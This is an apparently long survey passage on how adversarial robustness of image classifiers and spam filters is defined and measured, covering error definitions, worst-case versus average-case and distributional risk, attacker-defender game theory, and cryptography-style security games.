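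With a larger perturbation budget, the ball around an input is more likely to include clear examples of another class. Robust accuracy still counts the original label as correct for those examples, so a network can score higher while becoming worse at the task, and the score alone does not reveal this.

### Using a definition that requires missing labels

The error-region definition is right for most security problems because a system acts on the input it receives. If a spammer rewrites an advertisement until it is no longer spam, a filter that delivers it has made no mistake. If someone alters a harmless picture until it shows something prohibited, a filter that still passes it has failed, even though its output matches the original picture's label.

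The corrupted-instance definition does suit tasks that require recovering what the input was before someone tampered with it. When a driver paints a 3 on a licence plate to look like an 8, a camera's reading of 8 matches the altered plate, but the police want the registered number. The definition also suits damaged sensors, such as the camera with dead pixels that Globerson and Roweis had in mind.

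The error-region definition is hard to apply in practice. Wang and colleagues call it "typically not measurable" because researchers usually have no labels for altered inputs. In their own work, Wang and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition. Suggala and colleagues' definition has the same problem as the error-region definition, since someone must check that the true label has not changed.

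People can still confirm individual errors by looking at an altered image and judging whether the classifier got it wrong, as Song and colleagues' paid workers did for thousands of images. Such checks give a lower bound on the risk. Showing that a ball contains no errors would require the true label of every image in it, and there are far too many to look at.

Invariance errors are also hard to find. The usual attacks follow the model's output and stop when it changes, but in an invariance error the output stays the same. Finding these errors requires another signal that the true label has changed, such as a person's judgement or a nearby real image of another class.

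Diochnos and colleagues suggest using the error-region condition as the definition and the other two to estimate it when labels are missing. On this view, robust accuracy is an estimate that can be too low or too high, even if the search for attacks is perfect. It is too low when a prediction that correctly changes with the true label is counted as an error, and too high when a prediction that misses such a change is counted as correct. Both mistakes should be rarer at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where photographs of different things lie far apart, than under the large L2 budgets researchers have tried on MNIST.

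## Worst-case, average-case and distributional risk, 2017 to 2022

Whichever definition of an error they choose, researchers still have to combine the results for many inputs, and many possible changes to each, into a single score. Robust accuracy is an average over randomly drawn test inputs, with each input scored under the worst change the attacker could make to it. Between 2017 and 2022, several groups proposed replacing the worst case with a less strict criterion, and others let the attacker alter the whole distribution of inputs.

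The choice between worst-case and average-case risk can reverse the ranking of two models. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital whose scanners add random noise to their images. Suppose network A correctly classifies 80% of scans under every permitted change but misreads half of the noisy versions of the other 20%, while network B misreads 5% of the noisy versions of every scan. A's robust accuracy is 80% and B's is zero, because B misreads some version of every scan. Under random noise, A is right 90% of the time and B 95%. The hospital should buy B, but a buyer who expects attackers should prefer A.

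### Between the average and the maximum

In the table below, ℓ(x′) is the model's loss on an altered input x′, measured against the original input's label. If ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the results are error rates. Eₓ is the average over test inputs from the data source P₀. δ is a change within the norm ball, and E_δ is the average over random changes, usually drawn uniformly from the ball.

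| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average over random changes | Eₓ E_δ ℓ(x + δ) |
| Norm of order q | Eₓ [E_δ ℓ(x + δ)^q]^(1/q) |
| Quantile with tolerance τ | Eₓ [the smallest u that ℓ(x + δ) exceeds for at most a share τ of changes] |
| Worst case in the ball | Eₓ max_δ ℓ(x + δ) |
| Worst distribution | max E_{x∼P} ℓ(x), over all P within distance r of P₀ |

The first four differ in how much weight they give to rare failures. Suppose the loss on one image is 10 for changes that fool the model and 0 for all others.

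| Measure | 1% of the ball fails | One millionth of the ball fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Norm, q = 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Norm, q = 10 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.1% | 10 | 0 |
| Worst case | 10 | 10 |

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed measuring robustness with a q-norm of the losses across the ball of allowed changes. This norm is separate from the Lp norm that sets the ball's shape. At q = 1 it is the average loss, and as q grows it gives more weight to large losses and approaches the maximum. They argue that people probably want a measure between the two, since the worst case can depend on a vanishingly small region and the average can hide a small region that matters. For large q, random sampling estimates the norm badly because it rarely finds the changes with high losses. Their method starts with random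 changes, shifts gradually towards ones with higher losses, and takes the geometric mean of the losses along the way.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, objected that the value of q has no clear relationship to the model's robustness. Their quantile is easier to interpret. With a tolerance of 1%, a classifier succeeds on an image if it labels at least 99% of the ball correctly. The quantile is hard to optimise directly, so they train on the average loss over the worst share τ of changes, a measure financial analysts call conditional value at risk. This average is never smaller than the quantile. For example, if 1% of the ball has a loss of 10, the rest has a loss of 0 and τ is 5%, then the quantile is 0 and the average over the worst 5% is 2.

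They tested networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per value.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random changes | Images with 99% of the ball correct | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Mądry's method | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Robey's method | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Robey and colleagues' network withstands nearly all perturbations on almost 90% of images, and it loses almost no accuracy on unaltered images. But projected gradient descent finds a perturbation that fools it on practically every image.

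A linear classifier shows how both can be true. Only the part of a change that points towards the decision boundary matters, and in many dimensions a random change is almost perpendicular to that direction. A random change from an L2 ball of radius ε in d dimensions typically moves the image about ε/√d towards or away from the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so √d is about 55, and 99% of random changes move the image towards the boundary by less than 0.042ε. An image therefore passes the 99% test if it is at least 0.042ε from the boundary, but it must be ε away to withstand every change.

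Robey and colleagues proved a related result for two classes with Gaussian distributions. For any tolerance above zero, the best linear classifier's risk exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows, but this gap does not shrink when the tolerance is zero. They present this as an advantage, since a classifier in high dimensions can be robust to most changes with almost no loss of accuracy. But this loss is small because the classifier needs very little resistance to changes in the one direction that an attacker would choose.

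### Moving the whole distribution

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) gave the attacker a budget for the data as a whole. They treat the distribution of inputs as mass that the attacker can move. The attacker may choose any distribution P within Wasserstein, or transport, distance r of the original, P₀. This distance is the least average movement of mass needed to turn one distribution into the other.

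Because the limit applies to the average, the attacker can move some inputs farther by moving others less. Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs, of which four lie 2.5 from the nearest error and six lie 5 away. An attacker who may move each input by at most 1 causes no errors. If the attacker may instead move them by 1 on average, the total movement allowed is 10, which is just enough to move the four closer inputs 2.5 each and cause an error on all of them. The error rate rises from zero to 40%.

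This example uses distance as the cost, while Sinha and colleagues mostly use squared distance. With either cost, the worst distribution is at least as bad as the worst case in a ball with the same budget. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) also describes the usual distributional requirement as the stronger one.

A bound in the other direction comes from *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025). If the average distance moved is m, at most a share m/R of the mass can move farther than R. The rest stays within balls of radius R, so

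(error rate after the shift) ≤ (worst-case error rate in balls of radius R) + m/R.

In the example, m = 1. When R is just below 2.5, the balls contain no errors and the bound is just above 1/2.5, or 40%, which is what the attacker achieved. Researchers can therefore use norm-ball results to bound the damage from a change in the data if they know how far the data may move on average.

To compute the worst distribution, Sinha and colleagues replaced the fixed budget with a price γ. For each original input z₀, the attacker looks for the z that maximises

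ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z₀),

where c is the cost of the change. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer weighed gain against cost in the same way in 2004. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, this expression has a single peak, so gradient ascent reliably finds the best change. The result is a certificate, an upper limit on the average loss under every distribution within distance r. It equals γr, plus the average of the maximised expression over the training data, plus an allowance for sampling error.

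The certificate is easy to compute only when the attacker faces a large penalty for changing inputs, so it covers only small to moderate changes. It also requires smooth networks, which rules out the widely used ReLU activation, whose slope jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues warn that the term that allows for sampling error may make the bound too large to be practical in security-critical uses. On MNIST, their method matched or beat other kinds of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

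The distributional and pointwise measures coincide if the limit applies to every part of the mass instead of to the average. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, a 2019 paper, stated this equivalence, and Pydi and Jog worked out precise conditions for it in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. They use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞, which is the farthest that any of the mass has to move, ignoring a share of probability zero. Then

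max_{W∞(P, P₀) ≤ ε} E_{x∼P} ℓ(x) = E_{x∼P₀} max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(x′).

On the left-hand side, the attacker can change the distribution as long as no point moves farther than ε. The most damaging choice is to move every point to the worst position within its reach, and the right-hand side measures the resulting loss. The equality assumes that each point keeps its original label, as under the standard rules, and that the loss meets a technical condition, which any loss function used in practice would satisfy. Stating the problem in terms of distributions therefore doesn't make the attacker stronger, but limiting only the average distance does, because the attacker can then move some points farther than others.

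The same picture gives the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can achieve. Suppose two classes are equally common, and at most 10% of the inputs in one can be paired with inputs in the other that lie within 2ε of them. The attacker can move both members of each pair to the point midway between them, where any classifier must misclassify one. The lowest achievable risk is then 5%, however much data or computing power the defender has.

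### Measuring very rare failures

Engineers often need a failure rate even when no attacker is present. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) give the example of a network that recognises objects in a self-driving car's path. The network will almost certainly make some errors, so the manufacturer can't expect to prove that it makes none, but still has to decide whether it is safe enough to sell. Webb and colleagues propose estimating the probability that a random change to the input, within a given region, makes the network fail.

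For a failure rate of one in a million, plain sampling needs about 100 million trials to see 100 failures. Webb and colleagues used a version of adaptive multi-level splitting, which reaches rare failures in stages. It uses a quantity s, the highest raw score of any other class minus the raw score of the originally predicted class. The network's answer changes once s reaches zero.

1. Draw a set of random changes, say 1,000, and calculate s for each.
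2. Set a level that the top tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or falls below the level.
5. Repeat with higher levels until the level reaches zero.

The failure probability is the product of the shares of copies that survive each stage. Six stages with a tenth surviving each time give 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 100 small steps per copy, this takes about half a million runs of the network. If the network never fails, the stages would continue forever, so the method stops and reports zero when its estimate drops below a chosen threshold. Any failure it finds proves that the network can fail, but a report of zero is only statistical evidence that it can't. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes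 that other researchers have used the method to estimate how often driving software fails.

Wang and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, extended the measure from one input to a whole dataset. The average over a dataset is easier to calculate because a few fragile images account for most of it, and errors in estimating the others largely cancel out. One random change per image was often enough to estimate it. Training on this measure amounts to adding noise to the training images and takes no more computation than ordinary training.

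On CIFAR-10 test images, with changes of about 8/255, an ordinary network was 89.4% accurate under random noise and 0.0% accurate under a seven-step gradient attack. Training on noise of that size raised accuracy to 92.4% under noise but only 0.2% under attack. A network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method was 88.1% accurate under noise and 40.1% accurate under attack.

Robustness to noise also carried over better from training images to new ones than robustness to attack did. Under attack, the network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method was 67.3% accurate on training images, 27.2 points more than on test images. Under noise of the same size, the gap was at most about 8 points for any network. Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. Their upper bound on the gap for random noise grows only with the logarithm of the width of the network's largest layer, whereas a related measure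 for attacks grows at least with the square root of the input's dimension. They say this suggests, but does not prove, that the gap under attack can be much larger. They also stress that their measure does not replace adversarial risk.

### When one millionth of the ball fails

Suppose one millionth of the ball around an image fools a model. Random noise then almost never causes an error. But an attacker who makes a million independent random tries succeeds at least once with probability

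1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

A million tries take about 17 minutes at a thousand a second. An attacker with a copy of the model can make them all in private and submit only the change that works.

A directed search may need far fewer tries than random sampling. If a two-class linear classifier misclassifies one millionth of the L2 ball of radius ε around a CIFAR-10 image, the image lies about 0.086ε from the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can cross the boundary in one step, using less than a tenth of the allowed perturbation. An attacker who sees only the model's numerical score can work out the weights with 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for a change to each of its 3,072 values. Neural networks are not linear, but seven gradient steps were enough to fool Wang and colleagues' ordinary network on practically every test image.

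Ciphers also rely on small probabilities, since an attacker can always guess the key. But an attacker who tries a wrong key for a good cipher learns nothing about how close the guess was. With a classifier, the attacker can tell from the scores whether a change has brought the input closer to an error. Webb and colleagues' estimator uses these scores, without gradients, to measure failure rates, and anyone who measures a one-in-a-million rate this way also finds some of the failing inputs.

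Errors can be far rarer than this and still lie close to most inputs. In Gilmer and others' synthetic task, a classifier had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, and they could reliably find errors when its test error was below one in 100 million. The geometry resembles that of Diochnos and colleagues' bit strings. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, two random points are typically about 1.41 apart. But if errors cover one hundred-millionth of the surface, at least half of all points lie within about 0.25 of an error. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the proof extends to any task whose inputs are spread uniformly over such a sphere.

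The worst case is therefore the right target against an attacker who can search, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that the usual tests measure a substitute, the loss at whatever change a particular attack finds. A model can improve on this substitute without becoming safer if its errors become harder for that attack to find, which they call "obscurity to an adversary". They adapted gradient-free optimisation methods into attacks and reduced the accuracy of several recent defences to near zero. A score from a weak attack, like one from random noise, leaves out the errors that a better search would find.

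### When an average is justified

A sensible rule is to average over random outcomes and take the worst case over the attacker's choices. The encryption game follows this rule, since its probabilities come from the challenger's random key and coin flip, while the attacker may choose any messages and any efficient strategy.

By this rule, an average is the better measure for accidental disturbances, such as those from noisy scanners or worn sensors, where nobody is looking for the most harmful change. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) argues that worst-case definitions are too strong for systems facing such disturbances, and proposes instead that a network be robust with high probability on inputs drawn from their natural distribution. But the average is only as reliable as the assumed distribution. Wang and colleagues advise covering every kind of disturbance that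 matters, and got good results by training on larger disturbances than they expected in use.

Some attacks call for a mixture of worst-case and average-case risk. Someone who holds a printed picture in front of a camera chooses the print but has little control over the lighting or the exact angle. A suitable measure would average the loss over lighting and angle for each possible print, then take the highest of those averages.

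Query limits can also justify using an average-case measure, but only if the attacker has to guess blindly. If a random try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, ten tries have about a 1 in 100,000 chance. This protection disappears if the attacker can search on a copy of the model or a similar one, because the first query to the real model may then succeed. It also weakens with many attackers. If 100,000 accounts make ten random tries each, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%.

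Whether to average over inputs also depends on the attacker. The average suits an attacker who must disguise one particular image that the defender could not have predicted. If a troll can start from any prohibited picture, the definition should take the worst case over inputs as well, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

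## Who moves first, 2011 to 2023

Taking the worst case over the attacker's choices assumes that the attacker chooses after seeing the defence. If the attack comes first, the defender can build a model to stop that one attack, which is much easier. Some disputes about whether a defence works arose because the two sides made different assumptions about who moves last.

### Two filters and two kinds of spam

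Suppose an email provider can run only one of two filters. The text filter catches spam written as text and misses spam sent as a picture, while the picture filter does the opposite. A spammer can send either kind.

| | Text spam | Picture spam |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | blocked | delivered |
| Picture filter | delivered | blocked |

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move and the follower sees it before replying. If the provider leads, the spammer always sends the kind of spam the filter misses. If the spammer leads, the provider installs the matching filter and blocks all the spam.

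In simultaneous play, neither side sees the other's move before choosing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. It is pure if both sides make fixed choices, and mixed if at least one chooses at random. This game has no pure equilibrium, since in every cell of the table one side could gain by switching. In the mixed equilibrium, both sides choose by flipping a fair coin, and half the spam arrives. A provider who used the text filter 70% of the time would do worse, because the spammer could send only pictures and get 70% of them through.

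The provider can safely announce that it flips a fair coin to choose between two filters, as long as the spammer cannot see the result. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again, with the result as the secret. But if the provider flips once and keeps the chosen filter, a spammer with a test account can identify that filter with one message. Flipping again for each message prevents this, although a spammer who sends ten copies still has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one through.

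Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, give a less symmetric example. With one choice of numbers, it is equivalent to a spam game in which the text filter misses half of all text spam. The provider then lets through all the spam if it chooses first and half if it chooses second. If the provider and the spammer choose at the same time, the provider should use the text filter two-thirds of the time, and two-thirds of the spam gets through. Gao and colleagues prove that the same order holds for neural networks of a fixed size attacked within a norm ball on a finite set of images. The network's loss is at least as high when the defender leads as in simultaneous play, and at least as high in simultaneous play as when the attacker leads.

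### Senders who are not pure opponents

In these examples, whatever one side gains the other loses. Real spammers want to make money, and harming the provider is only a side effect. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) therefore gives the two sides separate cost functions. The sender's function penalizes altering messages, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model. The provider moves first by publishing a linear filter with weights w, and then a single player representing all senders, honest and dishonest, responds.

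In the simplest version, each email costs its sender

(spam score after the change) + (ρ/2) × (size of the change)²,

where size is the L2 norm and ρ is the price of altering an email. The cheapest reply is to change every email by −w/ρ, which lowers its score by ‖w‖²/ρ. If ‖w‖ is 2 and ρ is 8, every score falls by 0.5. An ordinary support vector machine trains its filter to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1. A filter that expects the senders' reply aims for 1.5 and −0.5 instead, so that the scores are right after the change.

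Brückner and Scheffer tested several filters on four collections of email. They trained each filter on 400 old messages and ran it on later mail, split by date into 20 parts per collection. They mainly compared F-measures, which combine the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that really is spam. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 of the 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Against a version that assumed senders wanted to do as much damage as possible, the counts were 48 and 9, which suggests that treating spammers as pure opponents is too pessimistic. The tests show that planning for change helps with real spam. They can't confirm that spammers respond as the model predicts, because none of the later mail was written in response to these filters.

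Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied the simultaneous version. Playing an equilibrium strategy is sensible here only if neither side sees the other's move, each knows the other's cost function and options, both act rationally, and exactly one equilibrium exists. If there are two and each side plays its part in a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues proved that there is exactly one equilibrium when changes are penalized heavily enough for both players. With equal weight on every email, it suffices that ρ times the provider's own penalty on large weights is at least 1. Spammers who can probe a filter violate the first condition, and Brückner and Scheffer warn that an equilibrium filter may then be a bad choice.

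In an August 2011 preprint of the simultaneous-move study, Brückner and colleagues compared ordinary logistic regression with its equilibrium version. The table gives the F-measure on unchanged email and on email altered as the equilibrium predicts.

| Email collection | Ordinary, unchanged mail | Equilibrium, unchanged mail | Ordinary, altered mail | Equilibrium, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
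| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the equilibrium filter scores 0.033 lower than the ordinary filter if senders do nothing and 0.013 higher if they adapt. By Goodfellow's break-even reasoning, it is worth using only if the chance that senders adapt exceeds about 72%. On the mailing lists, that threshold is about 14%. Brückner and colleagues generated the altered mail from the model because they could not be certain that real spammers play an equilibrium. That mail was also a response to the equilibrium filter, so a spammer who studied the ordinary filter could have reduced its performance more.

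Moving first rather than simultaneously made little difference on real email from a later period. The Stackelberg filter, which moves first, beat the simultaneous-move equilibrium version of logistic regression in 16 comparisons and lost in 14.

Whether a defender needs to randomise depends on which classifiers the model allows. Brückner and colleagues allow only smoothly adjustable filters of a given form, and their equilibrium is pure, meaning that neither side randomises. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, allow every possible classifier and find that the defender must randomise. In their model, an attacker who is caught incurs a fixed penalty but keeps the reward from the attack, as when a malicious app earns money before a store removes it. In equilibrium, the defender chooses a threshold at random and flags any behaviour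 whose reward to an attacker exceeds it. The attacker mostly imitates normal users, but only in the kinds of behaviour that bring the highest rewards.

### Equilibria inside the norm ball

In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) applied the same ideas to small perturbations. Their attacker may move every input by at most ε. Without a penalty for moving inputs, the attacker loses nothing by pushing them all towards the decision boundary, including those that can't reach it. For two bell-shaped classes of equal size and spread, the best boundary then stays where it was, so neither side gains by changing. Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as trivial. They show that no pure equilibrium exists once the attacker is penalized even slightly, either for each input moved or for the distance moved.

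To see why, suppose a classifier labels numbers above 0 positive and the attacker can move each number by 1. An attacker penalized for each input it moves will move only those that can cross 0. Positives between 0 and 1 then land below 0, and negatives between −1 and 0 land above it. The defender's best reply is to swap the labels in those two intervals, which defeats the original attack and forces the attacker to find a new one.

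The missing equilibrium does not prove Pinot and colleagues' conclusion that no deterministic classifier can be more robust than all others against every attack. If the text filter in the first example caught a tenth of picture spam, there would still be no pure equilibrium, but the text filter would be the better choice for a provider who has to move first. Gao and colleagues prove that a best first move also exists among neural networks of a fixed size. Adversarial training, the usual name for Mądry and colleagues' method, would find that move if it used a suitable loss and solved both the attacker's and the defender's problems exactly, but nobody can solve them exactly for a large network.

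Randomising can still improve on any fixed choice. Pinot and colleagues prove that mixing a classifier with a second one, chosen as the best response to the strongest attack on the first, always lowers the worst-case risk if the proportions are right. This risk includes the attacker's penalty. In one of their figures, an attacker can turn eight points into errors. Adversarial training protects five of them but exposes four others, leaving seven errors. Under a random choice between the original classifier and a second one, two of the original eight attacks always work, the other six work half the time, and three new ones also work half the time. The expected number of errors is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

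On CIFAR-10, they combined an adversarially trained network, used 80% of the time, with a second network trained on attacks against the first. They reported 55% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The attacker knew both networks and how often each was used, but not which one would answer.

The 55% is probably too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as robust as the one tested alone, it gets 42% right, and even a perfect second network would bring the average only to

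0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%.

The attack on the mixture therefore did worse than this simpler attack would have. This is another hardness inversion, so the experiment does not show how much randomising helped.

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides randomise, and *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) takes up that question. Gao and colleagues prove that one exists for networks of a fixed size and a finite set of images. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) makes the problem small enough to solve by listing known attacks and defences in a finite table. It then uses linear programming to find the best probabilities for choosing among them. The solution is optimal only against the attacks in the table, not against new ones an attacker might invent.

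An attacker who has no access to the model has to move first. Gao and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Bose and others of this "no-box" case, in which one attack must work against a whole class of networks. They show that a best such attack exists for networks of a fixed size. In Pinot and colleagues' game, an attack that has to work on unknown classifiers always does worse than one made for a known classifier, so keeping a model secret gives the defender some advantage until the attacker learns what the model is.

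Adversarial training alternates between attacking the model and updating it. With the two spam filters, this would never settle: the spammer responds to the text filter with picture spam, the defender switches to the picture filter, the spammer returns to text spam, and the defender returns to the text filter. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that alternating best replies may fail to converge even in a simple game with linear classifiers. Every equilibrium of that game selects the same robust classifier, so the failure there comes from the training procedure.

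### Who adapts faster

Outside a single experiment, both sides keep adapting. Strategic classification studies people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a decision rule, such as loan applicants who open extra credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. In the standard model, which Hardt and others used in 2016, the institution leads and applicants respond immediately. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the side that adapts more slowly is effectively the leader.

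If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their messages to it, so the provider leads. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a message that gets past the current filter will soon face a different one. The spammers then lead, because they have to choose messages that will still work after the filter has reacted. Zrnic and colleagues cite a similar case in which ride-share drivers went offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the shortage, and came back when fares had risen.

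"Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?" proves that if one side adapts much faster than the other, ordinary learning methods lead to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the faster side reacts to the slower one. In one model, where people's true labels stay fixed, both sides prefer that the institution react. But the proofs cover results over many rounds and assume that the institution can measure how fast people adapt. A fast filter still delivers the spam that arrives before its next update, and a provider can only retrain on attacks it has noticed.

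### The dispute over detectors

By 2017, several groups had reported that adversarial examples differ statistically from ordinary images, so a detector could flag them. Carlini and Wagner then bypassed ten detection methods in a single paper. Gilmer and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the order of moves. An attack that does not depend on the defender's model produces inputs from a fixed distribution, so a defender who collects samples can train a detector on them, just as the provider installs the picture filter after seeing picture spam. If the attack depends on the detector, there is no fixed distribution to learn.

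Both sets of results can be correct, because the detectors worked against attacks that their designers had fixed in advance and failed against an attacker who adapted to them. The successful tests were still weak evidence of security, since someone who wants to get past a published detector has good reason to study it first. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this cycle of claims and refutations.

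### Released models, patched services and one-off attacks

A company that releases a model's parameters for anyone to download has to move first, as the defender does in the norm-ball game. The company cannot recall the copies, and attackers can study them for years, so the defence should hold against the best attack they can design in response. Randomising on each input can still help, but only if the attacker loses something by failing once.

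It is harder to say who moves first when an operator can patch an online service. The operator moves first between patches, but over months the side that adapts more slowly does. Brückner and colleagues suggest repeated simultaneous play as a model for a defender who adds each attack to the training data and updates the filter. An operator who can patch the service can tolerate a weaker model if it notices attacks quickly and each successful attack does little harm, as with most spam.

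Fast patching does not help the victim of a one-off attack, such as a thief unlocking a stolen phone or an intruder passing a checkpoint. If the attacker can practise on an identical device, the defender has in effect moved first and cannot move again. If the attacker has to guess how the defence will behave, both sides in effect move at the same time, and an unpredictable defence is most useful because the attacker gets only one try.

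## Cryptographic security games for machine learning, 2018 to 2026

The encryption game specifies the order of moves, what each side knows and what counts as a win. Papers on adversarial examples often left one of these unspecified, which helped prolong the dispute over detectors. From 2018, several groups defined games for machine learning in the same format. Some kept the norm ball, while others replaced it with something closer to what people care about but much harder to define.

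### Evasion under chosen-sample attacks

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, call their game evasion under chosen-sample attacks, or EV-CSA. The attacker receives a perturbation budget ε, a set of ordinary labelled images, the number N of images to attack, and a description of the classifier C. For a white-box attacker, the description is complete. A "graybox" attacker may know the network but not the defence around it. The game then runs as follows:

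1. The attacker may send any input to a Classify oracle, which returns the classifier's label.
2. The attacker submits an original image x, an altered version x′ and a chosen wrong label yₜ to an Attack oracle.
3. The Attack oracle refuses the submission if the attacker has already used x. Otherwise, the attacker scores a point if C(x′) = yₜ and x′ lies within ε of x.
4. After N submissions, the game ends. The attacker's success rate is the number of points divided by N.

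The rule against reusing x stops the attacker from scoring repeatedly with trivial variations of one successful image.

The choice of N can greatly change the measured success rate of an attack on the same network. If the attack can succeed on three of ten images, its success rate is 30% with N = 10. With N = 3, the attacker can choose to submit only those three images, which raises the rate to 100%.

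Sharad and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered image that keeps its true class, but the Attack oracle in their game checks only the distance and the classifier's output, not the true class. In the untargeted version, the attacker scores if C(x′) ≠ C(x), which is the prediction-change definition.

The paper also differs from cryptography in how it defines success for the defender. A defence is "effective" against a particular attack if it makes that attack's success rate much lower, or forces the attacker to use a much larger budget for the same success rate. The definition sets no threshold for "much" and does not require the defence to work against other attacks.

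Sharad and colleagues used the game to test three defences that randomise the input, including their own, which adds noise to every pixel and then simplifies the image. On ImageNet, one version of their defence kept 53.44% accuracy against single-step attacks by a gray-box attacker. White-box attacks defeated all three defences, although more randomness forced the attacks to take more steps or make larger changes to the image. They suggest that randomness could still help where an attacker has to work in real time.

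*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which describes attacks on seven defences, argues that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Cryptographers do measure security by the attacker's work, but on a much larger scale. Making a key search ten times longer takes only about 3.3 extra bits of key, a small fraction of a 128-bit key.

### A hidden code in place of a key

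Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, give the defender a secret that works somewhat like a key. They train M binary classifiers, each on a random split of the classes into two groups. One classifier might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. Each class's codeword is the list of its M group assignments. To label an image, the system runs all M classifiers and finds the class whose codeword is closest to their answers. It outputs that class if fewer than a share r of the answers differ from the codeword, and otherwise abstains.

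The attacker knows the training data and the algorithm but not the groups. The security challenge fixes one correctly classified image in advance, such as the face of someone who wants to pass as another person. The attacker sends a single batch of queries, sees the answers, and submits a permitted change to the image. The attacker wins if the system mislabels the changed image, but not if it abstains.

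To see why this is hard, suppose M = 1,000 and r = 5%. The codewords for "cat" and "ship" differ in about 500 places, so an attacker who wants a cat labelled as a ship has to flip about 500 answers. If each flip fails with probability δ = 20%, about 100 answers will be wrong for "ship", and the system tolerates fewer than 50. Shi and colleagues bound the attacker's chance of success by

exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²),

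which is about 0.7% here. (This is for one target class. An attacker who would accept any of nine wrong labels could have up to nine times the chance.) With 2,000 classifiers, the bound falls to about 0.005%. M therefore plays a role similar to key length, because adding classifiers makes the attacker's chance shrink exponentially.

The proof is a reduction, as in cryptography, showing that anyone who can defeat the whole system could also change the answer of a single random classifier without querying it. Shi and colleagues assume that every permitted change has a non-negligible chance of failing against such a classifier. They tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 with two attacks at a budget of 8/255, and it held for most pairs of classes. It looked doubtful for frogs, because many images were easy to push towards "frog" however the other classes were grouped. An attacker who can choose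 which wrong label to cause would therefore choose "frog". The networks may have learned to detect frogs separately, which would explain the weakness.

The game also restricts the attacker more than the encryption game does. The attacker must submit all queries in one batch, so can't use one answer to choose the next query. Shi and colleagues tested ten rounds of queries experimentally, but their proof doesn't cover them, and they exclude attacks that make tens of thousands of adaptive queries. The secret is also harder to replace than a key, because a new code requires retraining all M classifiers. The permitted changes in their experiments still come from a norm ball.

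### Robustness that depends on computing power

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines a game closer in form to those used in cryptography. The challenger trains a classifier on random examples and gives the attacker a fresh example with its label. The attacker can query the classifier, may change up to b bits of the example, and wins if the classifier gives the wrong label without abstaining. The security parameter is the input length n. The classifier is computationally robust with risk R if every efficient attacker wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount.

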